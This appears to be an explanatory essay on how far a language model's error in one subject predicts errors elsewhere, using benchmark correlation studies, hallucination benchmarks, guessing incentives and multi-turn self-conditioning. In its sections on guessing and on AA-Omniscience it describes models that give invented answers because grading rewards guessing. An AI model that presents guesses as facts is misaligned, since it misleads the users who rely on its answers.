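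Epoch offers two explanations for why the first component dominates. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that each need their own work, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in either world.

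In the deep world, evidence that a model is weak at arithmetic is also evidence that it is weak in every other subject. In the contingent world, an arithmetic mistake may show only that the developer never worked on that kind of task. It could still be some evidence about the model's answers on leases, since a company with the money and care to cover one subject has probably covered others.

Epoch counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and long practical tasks and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch gives more weight to the fact that developers spend heavily on specialised training data, which they would hardly need if every improvement spread to other subjects by itself. But even with that spending, many improvements might still spread.

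Epoch suggests that a better test would be to find a benchmark of something unusual that models have not trained on, and see whether scores on it follow general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to this, using three tests adapted from neuropsychology: completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which favours the deep world. But the picture version of the pattern test alone had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. Ten models are too few to conclude that no relationship exists, though the result fits Epoch's finding that vision isn't closely correlated with other strengths.

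Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* warns that developers can make a model do very well on particular tests without improving it across the board. Doing this for one test would lower the correlations. But the correlations between the popular tests would rise if only some developers did it for all of them, even though the models' abilities on ordinary questions might be no more closely linked than before. Epoch AI sees some signs that developers of models with downloadable weights do this more than other developers do.

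### Old models and new ones

Newer models are better at nearly everything, which can by itself produce a high correlation between scores in different subjects. For example, an older generation of models might average 40% on each of two tests, and a newer generation 90%. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5 points, and scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. Across equal numbers of models from both generations, the correlation is 0.96. But if someone already knows that a model belongs to the newer generation, its score on one test doesn't help her predict its score on the other.

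Epoch acknowledges this problem. Its data for METR's test of how long a task models can complete runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings have more room to differ from those on other benchmarks.

Krakauer examined how scores on 14 benchmarks move together across 39 models released between 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82.

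He then took the five benchmarks for which 19 models had complete results and fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each. Subtracting the line leaves how much better or worse a model did than expected for its release date. The average correlation among these differences was 0.71, and the first component held 77% of the variance, down from 90%. Krakauer compares the 0.71 with 0.82, but 0.82 is the average for the wider set of eight benchmarks. A first component of 90% implies an average correlation of about 0.87 for these five, so correcting for release date probably lowered the correlation by more than his comparison suggests.

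Another way to remove the effect of time is to compare only models from the same period. Krakauer did this with tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and writing short programs.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
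| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of the general factor. In his account, developers first all took the same approach of building ever larger models, which improved every skill together, and then began to specialise, above all with models that reason at length before answering.

The fall to 64% is very weak evidence for this. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024 to remove any connection between the tests, one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of 64% or more. Chance produces such shares even more often with four models. The last row is therefore compatible with there being no general factor, and also with one that has hardly weakened. Krakauer calls the fall a descriptive observation that needs more data.

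The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, compares a figure based on eight models with one based on seven. With seven models, a single correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.96. Averaging over six pairs gives a somewhat steadier estimate, but every pair uses the same seven models. The tests were also becoming too easy. When the best models all score above 90%, the remaining differences between them are partly luck, which lowers correlations even if the models are no more specialised than before.

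The middle rows still show a strong positive relationship among models released within about a year of each other. Shuffling hardly ever produced first components as large as the ones in these rows. Release dates therefore explain only part of the correlations.

### Size, copies and missing scores

A model's size has a similar effect. Larger models, which have more adjustable numbers, tend to do better on everything, and users often know whether they have a company's flagship or its small, cheap version. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) looked at 19 groups of difficult reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. The average rank correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size could predict.

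Individual pairs of tasks vary widely around these averages. Before the correction, Kearns found a correlation of 0.93 between two tasks that both involve looking up the properties of items in a list, but only 0.11 between judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and working out who is lying in a chain of statements. After the correction, a few of the correlations were slightly negative. All 19 tasks are supposed to test reasoning, so scores on two tasks don't necessarily move together just because the tasks share a label.

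Kearns also found that a standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor, accounting for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. He regards this factor as largely a stand-in for model size. When he allowed for scores flattening out near 0% and 100%, it split into two large factors, accounting for 41% and 37%, even before he added size to the analysis. A general factor can therefore look more or less dominant depending on the scale used for the scores.

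In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed how more than 4,000 models on the same leaderboard answered individual questions. They too found a strong general factor closely tied to model size, plus smaller factors specific to each benchmark. Some of these smaller factors moved in opposite directions. Models trained to follow instructions in a chat format tended to score higher on the factor for obeying precise instructions and lower on the factor for solving problems set out in stories.

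The four thousand models also provide less evidence than four thousand independent models would, because many are adjusted, merged or compressed versions of a few originals. A hundred near-copies of a model that is good at both mathematics and science will strengthen the correlation between the two, while adding little evidence beyond the original. Hardy and colleagues corrected for this in part of their work by accounting for who had submitted each model.

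The general factor also did poorly at identifying the very best models. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by it, correcting for noise, about 90% stayed in the same broad region of the leaderboard's top tenth, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Most people use models near the top, where differences are small and a correlation computed over the whole range overstates how well one score predicts another.

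Most other tables have the opposite weakness, too few models. Epoch required each pair of benchmarks to have at least five models in common. With exactly five, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over 105 pairs is more reliable, but the correlation for any single pair with so few models doesn't deserve much confidence. For its component analysis, Epoch filled in missing scores with estimates based on the five most similar models, which may make the scores look more regular than complete results would.

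If a user knows roughly how new and large her model is, a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 seems a better guess than 0.8. The lease example's 0.6 falls in that range. The spreads in the regression formula should also be smaller for her, which further reduces the effect of a blunder.

### Wrong answers and refusals

A benchmark that counts only correct answers doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an admission that the model doesn't know. Suppose two models each answer 70% of legal questions correctly. The first invents answers to the other 30%, while the second says it doesn't know the answer to 25% and gets 5% wrong. They receive the same score, but the first misleads its user six times as often. Researchers call invented answers hallucinations, and a model's hallucination rate need not follow its score.

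There is little evidence on whether models that hallucinate more on one task also hallucinate more on others. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested 14 models and found that those that wrote more accurate factual descriptions in Chinese were generally better at locating hallucinated passages in a text. The correlation was 0.83, or 0.74 using ranks. The study's explanation is that both tasks rely on the model's memory for facts. If so, the result may not extend to errors of reasoning or counting.

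*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that handle both pictures and text, and found a looser connection between hallucination and general ability. Stronger models did not necessarily hallucinate less, possibly because their fuller explanations give them more chances to say something false. The models' ranking also changed depending on how hallucinations were counted. Under one measure, a single unsupported fragment made the whole response count as a hallucination, which penalises long answers.

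When a request had no proper answer, hallucination rates were often close to 100% across families of models. As with the car-wash riddle, a user who catches a chatbot doing this learns little about how it compares with other chatbots. But she has reason to expect any model to hallucinate when she asks about a clause that her lease doesn't contain.

Neither study reports how strongly models' hallucination rates in one subject, such as law, correlate with their rates in another, such as medicine. That correlation would be closer to what a user needs than any correlation between benchmark scores.

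### Between models and within one

Even a perfect table of scores couldn't show whether a single model's errors cluster in time. Suppose a user asks the best of the five invented models 100 arithmetic questions and 100 legal questions over a month, and it gets 10 and 15 wrong. The 25 errors might be scattered at random through the month, or they might all fall on two days when the service passed her questions to an older model. If they fell on those two days, an arithmetic error should make her much more suspicious of a legal answer from the same afternoon, whereas it should hardly affect her opinion if the errors were scattered. The scores are 90% and 85% either way, so every correlation a researcher computes from them is the same.

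## How uneven a single model is across subjects

Public rankings combine a model's results on thousands of questions in many subjects, so anyone can look up roughly how good it is in general. A user who has done this before seeing the model make an arithmetic error should hardly change her opinion of its general ability. The error should then lower her trust in its answer about a lease only if skill with arithmetic and skill with leases are linked by more than general ability.

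### Correlation once the general level is known

Statisticians isolate that closer connection with a partial correlation. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between subjects A and B, and $r_{Ag}$ and $r_{Bg}$ are their correlations with the general level $g$, then

$$r_{AB\cdot g}=\frac{r_{AB}-r_{Ag}\,r_{Bg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{Ag}^2)(1-r_{Bg}^2)}}$$

The numerator subtracts the part of the correlation that the general level produces. The result is the correlation between A and B among models of the same general level.

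Epoch found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If a single factor produced all of it, and both subjects depended on that factor equally, each would have a loading of about 0.82, because 0.82 × 0.82 is roughly 0.68. No correlation would then be left between the subjects after controlling for the factor. If each loading were only 0.75, the factor would account for 0.56 of the 0.68. Dividing the remaining 0.12 by 0.44, the share of each subject's variance that the factor doesn't explain, gives a leftover correlation of 0.27.

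In the earlier lease example, an arithmetic error lowered the user's estimate for leases by about 2 points. Suppose that she had not looked up the model, and that one factor produced the whole correlation of 0.6. The effect of looking it up follows from

$$\text{fall in } B=\frac{\sigma_A\sigma_B}{1-m_A}\left[\ell_A\ell_B\,v+r_{AB\cdot g}\sqrt{(1-\ell_A^2)(1-\ell_B^2)}\right]$$

where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the loadings, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are her spreads before she looked anything up, and $v$ is the share of the variance in general level that she is still unsure about. If the ranking halves her uncertainty about the general level, $v$ is a quarter.

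| What she knows about the model's general level | Fall for leases, leftover correlation 0 | Fall for leases, leftover correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Roughly (uncertainty halved) | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Exactly | 0 points | 0.3 points |

Knowing even roughly how good the model is overall removes most of the effect. A remaining correlation of 0.2 restores only about a quarter of a point.

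### What one factor fails to explain

The Open LLM Leaderboard covers enough models for researchers to estimate the correlations between benchmarks that a general factor leaves unexplained. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, fitted a single general factor to the scores of 1,543 models on six benchmarks. The fit was decent but not good, so Federiakin added the one leftover correlation between two benchmarks that would improve it most, refitted, and repeated this until the fit was good. With scores corrected for lucky guesses, this took four of the 15 possible correlations.

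The four links involve five benchmarks. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers 14 fields, including law, health and physics. BBH has 23 difficult tasks, many of which need several steps of reasoning. MuSR consists of problems, such as murder mysteries, presented as stories of about a thousand words. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as using a given word a given number of times. In the table, the leftover correlations are Federiakin's, and the other two columns are calculated from his loadings.

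| Pair | Correlation from the general factor | Leftover correlation | Overall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | +0.18 | 0.65 |
| BBH and MuSR | 0.51 | +0.23 | 0.55 |
| GPQA and MuSR | 0.33 | +0.10 | 0.39 |
| IFEval and MuSR | 0.31 | −0.11 | 0.24 |

The correlations left over after accounting for the general factor add surprisingly little. A model that does unusually well on GPQA for its general level also tends to do so on MMLU-Pro, which makes sense because both test specialised knowledge. But this link raises the overall correlation between the two by only about 0.04, because the general factor already explains most of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores (MMLU-Pro's loading is 0.95).

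Overall, models that follow instructions well are also somewhat better at the mysteries, but among models of the same general level, those that follow instructions better do slightly worse on them. So when a model fails to follow an instruction, someone new to it should expect it to do slightly worse on a mystery, while someone who already knows its general level should expect it to do slightly better. Federiakin suggests that this negative link arises because some developers train for strict compliance and short answers while others train for open-ended reasoning.

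These particular pairs are not very secure. When Federiakin used scores without the correction for guessing, the procedure added five links, and only two matched the earlier four (GPQA with MuSR, and the negative link between IFEval and MuSR). The link between GPQA and MMLU-Pro disappeared, while competition mathematics and MMLU-Pro now had a leftover correlation of 0.21. Noise also hides some of the connection, so the true leftover correlations may be somewhat larger than the estimates. GPQA, for example, has only 448 questions, so chance alone moves a typical score by about two points.

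Leftover correlations were larger in an older version of the leaderboard, which had 3,792 models. The leftover correlation between school arithmetic and MMLU, an earlier and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, was 0.40, probably because MMLU includes many mathematical questions. Between a test of common-sense sentence completion and a test of resisting popular misconceptions, it was −0.56. However, the statistical model still fit poorly after Federiakin added both links, and a third produced an impossible negative variance, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact figures.

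Hardy and colleagues tested the single-factor idea on individual questions, using the newer leaderboard. They compared six structures, including one general factor, six unrelated factors (one for each benchmark), and a general factor plus six specific ones. They then predicted held-back answers and scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

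The general factor alone scored 0.90, and adding the specific factors raised this to 0.95. So a model's general level predicts a good deal about its individual answers, but its record on the benchmark itself adds something. Six unrelated factors also scored 0.95, although they were the worst of the six structures at reproducing the correlations between questions. Once there is a good record of a model's answers in one subject, its answers in other subjects don't seem to help much in predicting how it will do there.

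None of the six structures fully explained the results. Some pairs of questions still went together more than the structures predicted, and the benchmarks' names were a poor guide to which pairs. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions between benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures could still fit well. For a user, this means that the same weakness in a model can affect questions on different subjects, and that two legal questions may have little in common.

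The largest mismatch in the opposite direction involved MuSR and IFEval, whose questions were less correlated than the structures predicted. This agrees with the negative link Federiakin found, but it isn't independent confirmation because both studies used the same leaderboard and many of the same models.

Knowing only a model's size is much less useful than knowing its general level. Two models of equal size can differ a lot in overall ability. After Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores on 19 reasoning tasks, one dimension still accounted for about half of the variance. But one dimension wasn't enough to describe all the scores, and parallel analysis suggested keeping five factors, or six once size was removed. In the simplest version of the analysis, four tasks, including tracking objects as people swap them, depended mainly on a factor other than the dominant one.

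Kearns also hid one task at a time and used the other 18 to predict how the best fifth of models would do on it. The average squared error was 1.16 with five factors that took size into account, 1.47 with five principal components, and 3.56 with size alone. All three methods did badly on a task about sequences of events, and without it the errors fell to 0.89, 0.99 and 2.35. Results on other tasks are therefore a much better guide than size, but Kearns found no significant difference between the two methods that use them, even with that task included.

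The extension of Epoch's index to four skills, which also includes people, departs further from a single scale. Leading models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge but below human experts on abstract puzzles.

### Weaknesses that every model shares

The ADeLe Team, who developed another way of testing models, argue that it is inconsistent to believe both that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are jagged. They point out that factor analysis detects only what varies between the models in the sample. If nearly every model of a generation has an ability, or nearly every one lacks it, that ability won't appear as a factor.

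The point about factor analysis is right, but it also removes most of the inconsistency. Lowering every model's score on one test by the same amount leaves the correlations unchanged, as in the earlier example with law scores. If every model is 40 points worse at counting objects in pictures than at mathematics, then all the models are uneven in the same way, and a single factor can still explain all the differences between them. A user who already knows a model's general level, and knows that models count badly, therefore learns nothing about its mathematics from a miscount.

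This unevenness can also shrink quickly as developers fix weaknesses that all their models share. In March 2025, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues) described systems that solved extremely hard college-level mathematics but struggled with some basic arithmetic. By late 2026, the five best models were getting nearly all of the DeepMind exam's easy prompts right on a single attempt. Models that solve hard problems still fail some easy ones, but those failures seem to have become much rarer.

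A user needs results by subject to see where a particular model's strengths and weaknesses differ from those of other models at its level.

### Knowledge and guessing by subject

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, tested the factual knowledge of 36 models with 6,000 questions in six subjects: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a group that combines science, engineering and mathematics. Only an expert would be likely to answer the questions from memory. The models had no search tools and were told that admitting ignorance was better than a wrong answer.

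The main score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones equally, and gives nothing for declining to answer:

$$\text{index}=100\times\frac{\text{correct}-\text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

A separate hallucination rate measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one, instead of answering partially or declining.

No model led in every subject. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, so someone who knew only its overall rank would have underestimated it in science.

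The differences between leaders may be partly due to chance. If the questions were split evenly, each subject would have 1,000, and the index for a model like Claude 4.1 Opus would have a standard error of about 2.6 points per subject. A lead of a point or two in one subject would then be weak evidence of a real difference. A gap of nine places in the rankings is more likely to be real, though even that can be a small difference in score when many models score similarly.

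The top models differed far more in how often they guessed than in how much they knew. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of questions correctly, and Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36%. But GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, which means it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly. Claude's index of 4.8 implies that it answered about 31% incorrectly, a hallucination rate of roughly 50%.

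Jackson and colleagues also found that models with high general ability did not reliably have low hallucination rates. MiniMax M2 did well on the firm's general index and badly on this one, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse. A model's general ability is therefore a weaker guide to its tendency to invent facts than to its ability to solve problems. Someone who already knows a model's general ability can still learn something new from an invented answer, even when she would learn nothing new from an ordinary error.

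Newer models know much more but still guess. In a 2026 ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of questions right and had an index (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 43, so it got about 24% wrong. When it lacked the right answer, it therefore gave a wrong one about 73% of the time. The lowest such hallucination rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can't know much.

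If a model were willing to guess in every subject, one invented court case would be a good reason to doubt a drug dosage it gave. The firm's comparison by subject can't show whether a model guesses this way, because it uses the combined index. A model that has learned many facts and guesses freely can get the same index as one that has learned fewer and declines to answer when unsure. But a user can test for guessing by asking about a few obscure facts in each subject and seeing whether the model declines to answer.

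### Matching a question's demands to a model's abilities

A question's subject is only a rough guide to whether a model will answer it correctly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics benchmark. That average doesn't show how much the model's chance of success differs between very easy and very hard problems. Their method, ADeLe, rates questions and models on the same scales to predict performance on individual questions.

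The method first rates each question on 18 demands. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning and attention, five are branches of knowledge, and the last two are how unfamiliar the question is and how much work it takes. Each demand has a written scale that runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and checked that people agreed reasonably well with its ratings.

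They then tested 15 models on the questions. To measure an ability, they looked at how a model's success rate fell as questions demanded more of it, using only questions whose other demands were no higher. The model's ability is the level at which it has an even chance of success, so a model with a logical reasoning ability of 4 gets about half of the level 4 questions right.

Suppose a model makes a mistake in a calculation, and its user lowers her estimate of its quantitative reasoning. She then asks it two questions about the same lease. The first, who must repair the roof, requires close reading and some legal knowledge but no calculation, so she should trust that answer as much as before. The second, how to divide the roof bill between three flats by floor area, does require calculation, so she should trust that answer less.

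Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model, using its past results, to predict from a question's demands how likely the model was to answer correctly. The programs' average AUC, weighted toward stronger models, was 0.84 on new questions from tasks included in training, 0.81 on tasks left out of training, and 0.75 on entire benchmarks left out of training.

The predicted probabilities were also accurate on average. If the program gave a group of questions an 80% chance of success, the model got close to 80% of them right. The predictions were typically within about one percentage point of the real success rates for familiar tasks, and within about four for unseen benchmarks.

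Microsoft's *ADeLe* page describes the result as about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88, which is a different measure from accuracy. OpenAI's o1 got 84% of the questions right, so a program that always predicted success would have been 84% accurate for o1 without identifying which answers to doubt.

A user's own question about a lease is probably more like an unseen benchmark than a familiar task, so 0.75 is the more relevant figure. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, the program would rate the right one higher three times out of four. This is clearly better than chance, but the program still fails to predict many errors. The drop on unseen benchmarks was mostly in reasoning models, whose AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11, and most leading models now reason at length before answering.

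The method is probably worst at predicting blunders. A question that looks trivial will usually get low ratings for most demands, so the program will predict success. The scale for unfamiliarity might flag a trick riddle, but it would be less likely to flag a plain request to count some mugs.

Difficulty can matter more than the name of the subject. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a harder one. Many benchmarks also measure things not reflected in their names. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable skill in most other areas. Some of the correlation between benchmarks with different names may come from these shared requirements.

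The profiles also show that some abilities tend to rise together. Scores on the branches of knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Training models to reason step by step most clearly improved quantitative and logical reasoning, the ability to pick out relevant information and, surprisingly, answers to questions about what other people believe. Only about 300 questions tested that last ability. These gains appeared even in a small model with 7 billion adjustable numbers.

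Hardy and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Among models of the same general level, larger ones tended to do better on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge, but size made almost no difference to the BBH-specific factor. A small reasoning model may therefore be excellent at math and know very little law. A mistake about a statute would be some reason to doubt its answers about history, but hardly any reason to doubt its algebra.

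The newest models in the study were o1 and small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, all far weaker than the models of late 2026. The ADeLe Team acknowledges how much models have improved and has asked other researchers to help build new versions. On some scales, even the hardest questions were too easy to find o1's limits. The general pattern, in which knowledge depends on model size and reasoning on training, may well still hold, but the 2025 profiles are not a reliable description of today's chatbots.

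### Which subjects are close enough

The evidence supports three ways in which an error on one subject bears on answers about another. An error about specialised facts in one field is weak evidence that the model will get specialised facts wrong in another. An error in a multi-step problem lowers trust in the model's answers to other multi-step problems, even those about a story with no mathematics. An error in mathematics lowers trust in its answers to questions that require calculation in any field.

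The effects are small for someone who knows the model's general level. With the spreads from the lease example, an ordinary error on either GPQA or MMLU-Pro would lower her estimate for the other by about 0.14 points, given the leftover link between them. For BBH and MuSR, the drop would be 0.15 points. For school arithmetic and MMLU, which had the strongest positive link on the old leaderboard, it would be about 0.35. A failure to follow an instruction would instead raise her estimate for the mysteries by about a quarter of a point.

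No study here measured the correlation between counting letters or objects and reading a lease after accounting for a model's overall ability. The tasks share few obvious demands, so zero is a reasonable starting guess. Someone who doesn't know how good her chatbot is should still lower her estimate of its accuracy on the lease by a point or two after a miscount, but she would learn far more by looking the model up.

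## Which errors share a cause with other answers

A correlation between subjects averages over many kinds of error. Someone who can work out why a particular error happened can often judge the model's other answers more accurately than the correlation allows, because the cause determines which of them to doubt. If a model miscounts letters because of the way it receives text, the miscount is almost no reason to doubt its answers about a lease. But if the cause is that an outdated model is answering, every other answer from that model is in doubt too.

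### Letters, rare facts and bad sources

A program cuts text into tokens, which are chunks often several letters long, and passes each one to the language model as a number. "DEEPSEEK" might become D, EEP, SEE and K. Because the model doesn't receive the letters themselves, it can count them only if it has learned the spelling of each chunk from its training text, and it must then add up across chunks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains, and it answered two or three. A related model that reasons at length, and so can spell the word out first, correctly counted one.

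The same weakness affects anagrams, rhymes, spelling backwards and other work on single characters. It might matter when copying a long reference number from a lease, but not when explaining who repairs the roof. A user can test for it by typing the word with a space between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. If the count is then right, tokenization probably caused the error. Tokenization can't fully explain why the voice system kept giving the wrong count after spelling out "seventeen", because by then it had the letters separately.

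An error caused by a missing fact shares its cause with slightly more answers. Models learn grammar easily because it follows patterns, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday, so a model can know it only from having read it. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who reasoned that when many items in a sample have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. The proof holds even if the training text contains no errors.

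An AI's error about a rarely mentioned fact is a reason to doubt its answers about other obscure facts, such as a town's rules on letting property, but not about well-known ones. The model often gives different answers when asked again. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Answers that change from one fresh conversation to the next are almost certainly guesses. Consistency is weaker evidence that the model knows the answer, since it can make the same wrong guess every time.

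Many chatbots search the web and add what they find to the user's question. A wrong page can then cause a model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have got right. An article in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and colleagues asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o, now an old model. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

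A bad source affects whatever else the chatbot takes from it. It gives little reason to doubt answers drawn from other sources, although a chatbot that misses one retraction will probably miss others. The user can open the link, or paste in a document she trusts and ask again. If the new answer is correct, the chatbot can read well enough and the error came from the source.

### Guessing

Models that lack a fact often guess instead of saying so, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores none. A developer who wants a high score will end up with a model that guesses.

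They propose telling the model how sure it must be and setting the penalty to match. If $t$ is the required confidence, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a required confidence of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 50% sure loses a point on average by guessing. The one-point penalty in the AA-Omniscience index corresponds to a required confidence of 50%. Even on that test, a model gains by giving answers that it has a 40% chance of getting wrong.

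The habit can appear in any subject because the same grading rewards it in all of them. One visible result is invented references in scientific papers. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The audit can't show that a language model invented each false reference, but the sharpest rise came in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread.

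How many wrong answers guessing produces depends on how often the model lacks the answer. Suppose it knows the answers to 90% of a user's questions about leases. If it guesses wrongly on 30% of the rest, 3% of all its answers are wrong, and if it guesses wrongly on 80%, 8% are. For questions about obscure local cases, where it might know only 30% of the answers, the same two rates make 21% and 56% of its answers wrong. So an invented court case should lower a user's trust in obscure claims on any subject much more than their trust in answers that are common knowledge.

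A user can test whether a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer by asking about obscure facts or things that don't exist, such as a statute with a made-up name. If the model describes the statute, it is guessing.

### Errors that spread within a conversation

Each time a user sends a message, the model normally receives the whole conversation again, including its own earlier answers. It learned in training to continue text in a likely way, and a conversation full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

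In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this with a task that needs almost no knowledge. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first turn almost perfectly. But the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

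A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce that result too, since 0.955 to the 15th power is about 0.5. So Sinha and colleagues measured the accuracy of each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure still fell as the conversation went on.

Accuracy could have fallen simply because the conversation was getting longer. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still below its starting level, so length caused some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors in a history of the same length, an effect they call self-conditioning.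 Very large models, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but planted errors still made them less accurate.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering kept a stable accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals worked less reliably. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but they reached their context limit sooner, and the Qwen3 models that reason sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

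This is a single artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks. They judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, 33% on a simulated online shop and 48% on household chores in a text-based simulation. Those percentages are rough, because an agent may repeat a failed step only because it can't find an alternative, not because of its earlier errors.

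A newer paper, *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of work. The researchers put a wrong answer into the conversation, either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion, and then asked for a solution. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse on mathematics and 40% worse on coding. Going from one repeated mistake to five lowered performance by at least another 14%. Gemini was allowed a limited amount of reasoning before answering, so reasoning may reduce the problem less than the Qwen3 result suggests.

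The effect seems common in conversations where the user supplies information bit by bit. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced between 70% and 90% of the errors in its multi-turn tests to the model's earlier responses. Some of those responses were wrong, and others were acceptable at the time but became misleading once the user added more information.

None of these experiments shows that miscounting letters makes a chatbot's later answer about a lease worse. Sinha and colleagues kept to one task throughout, and Nam and colleagues repeated the same problem. On a new subject, the chatbot has less to copy from the old mistake, so the effect is probably smaller. But if it misreads the repair clause early in an hour-long conversation about a lease, every later answer that relies on that reading is suspect.

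### Why a fresh conversation helps

Starting a new conversation removes the earlier answers but doesn't change the model. If the earlier conversation caused the error, the error should mostly disappear. If the model lacks a fact, splits words awkwardly into tokens, or tends to guess, a new conversation won't fix that.

One try in the old conversation and one in a new one aren't enough, because a chance error also tends to disappear on a second attempt. Suppose the user regenerates the answer five times at the same point in the old conversation and gets five errors, then asks in five new conversations and gets five right answers. If the history made no difference, the chance of that pattern would be at most 1 in 1,024, the figure for a model that is right half the time. She should regenerate the answer instead of asking again further down, because each new wrong reply becomes part of the history.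 She should also turn off any memory feature that carries notes between conversations, and ask the question in the same words each time, without including her own guess at the answer.

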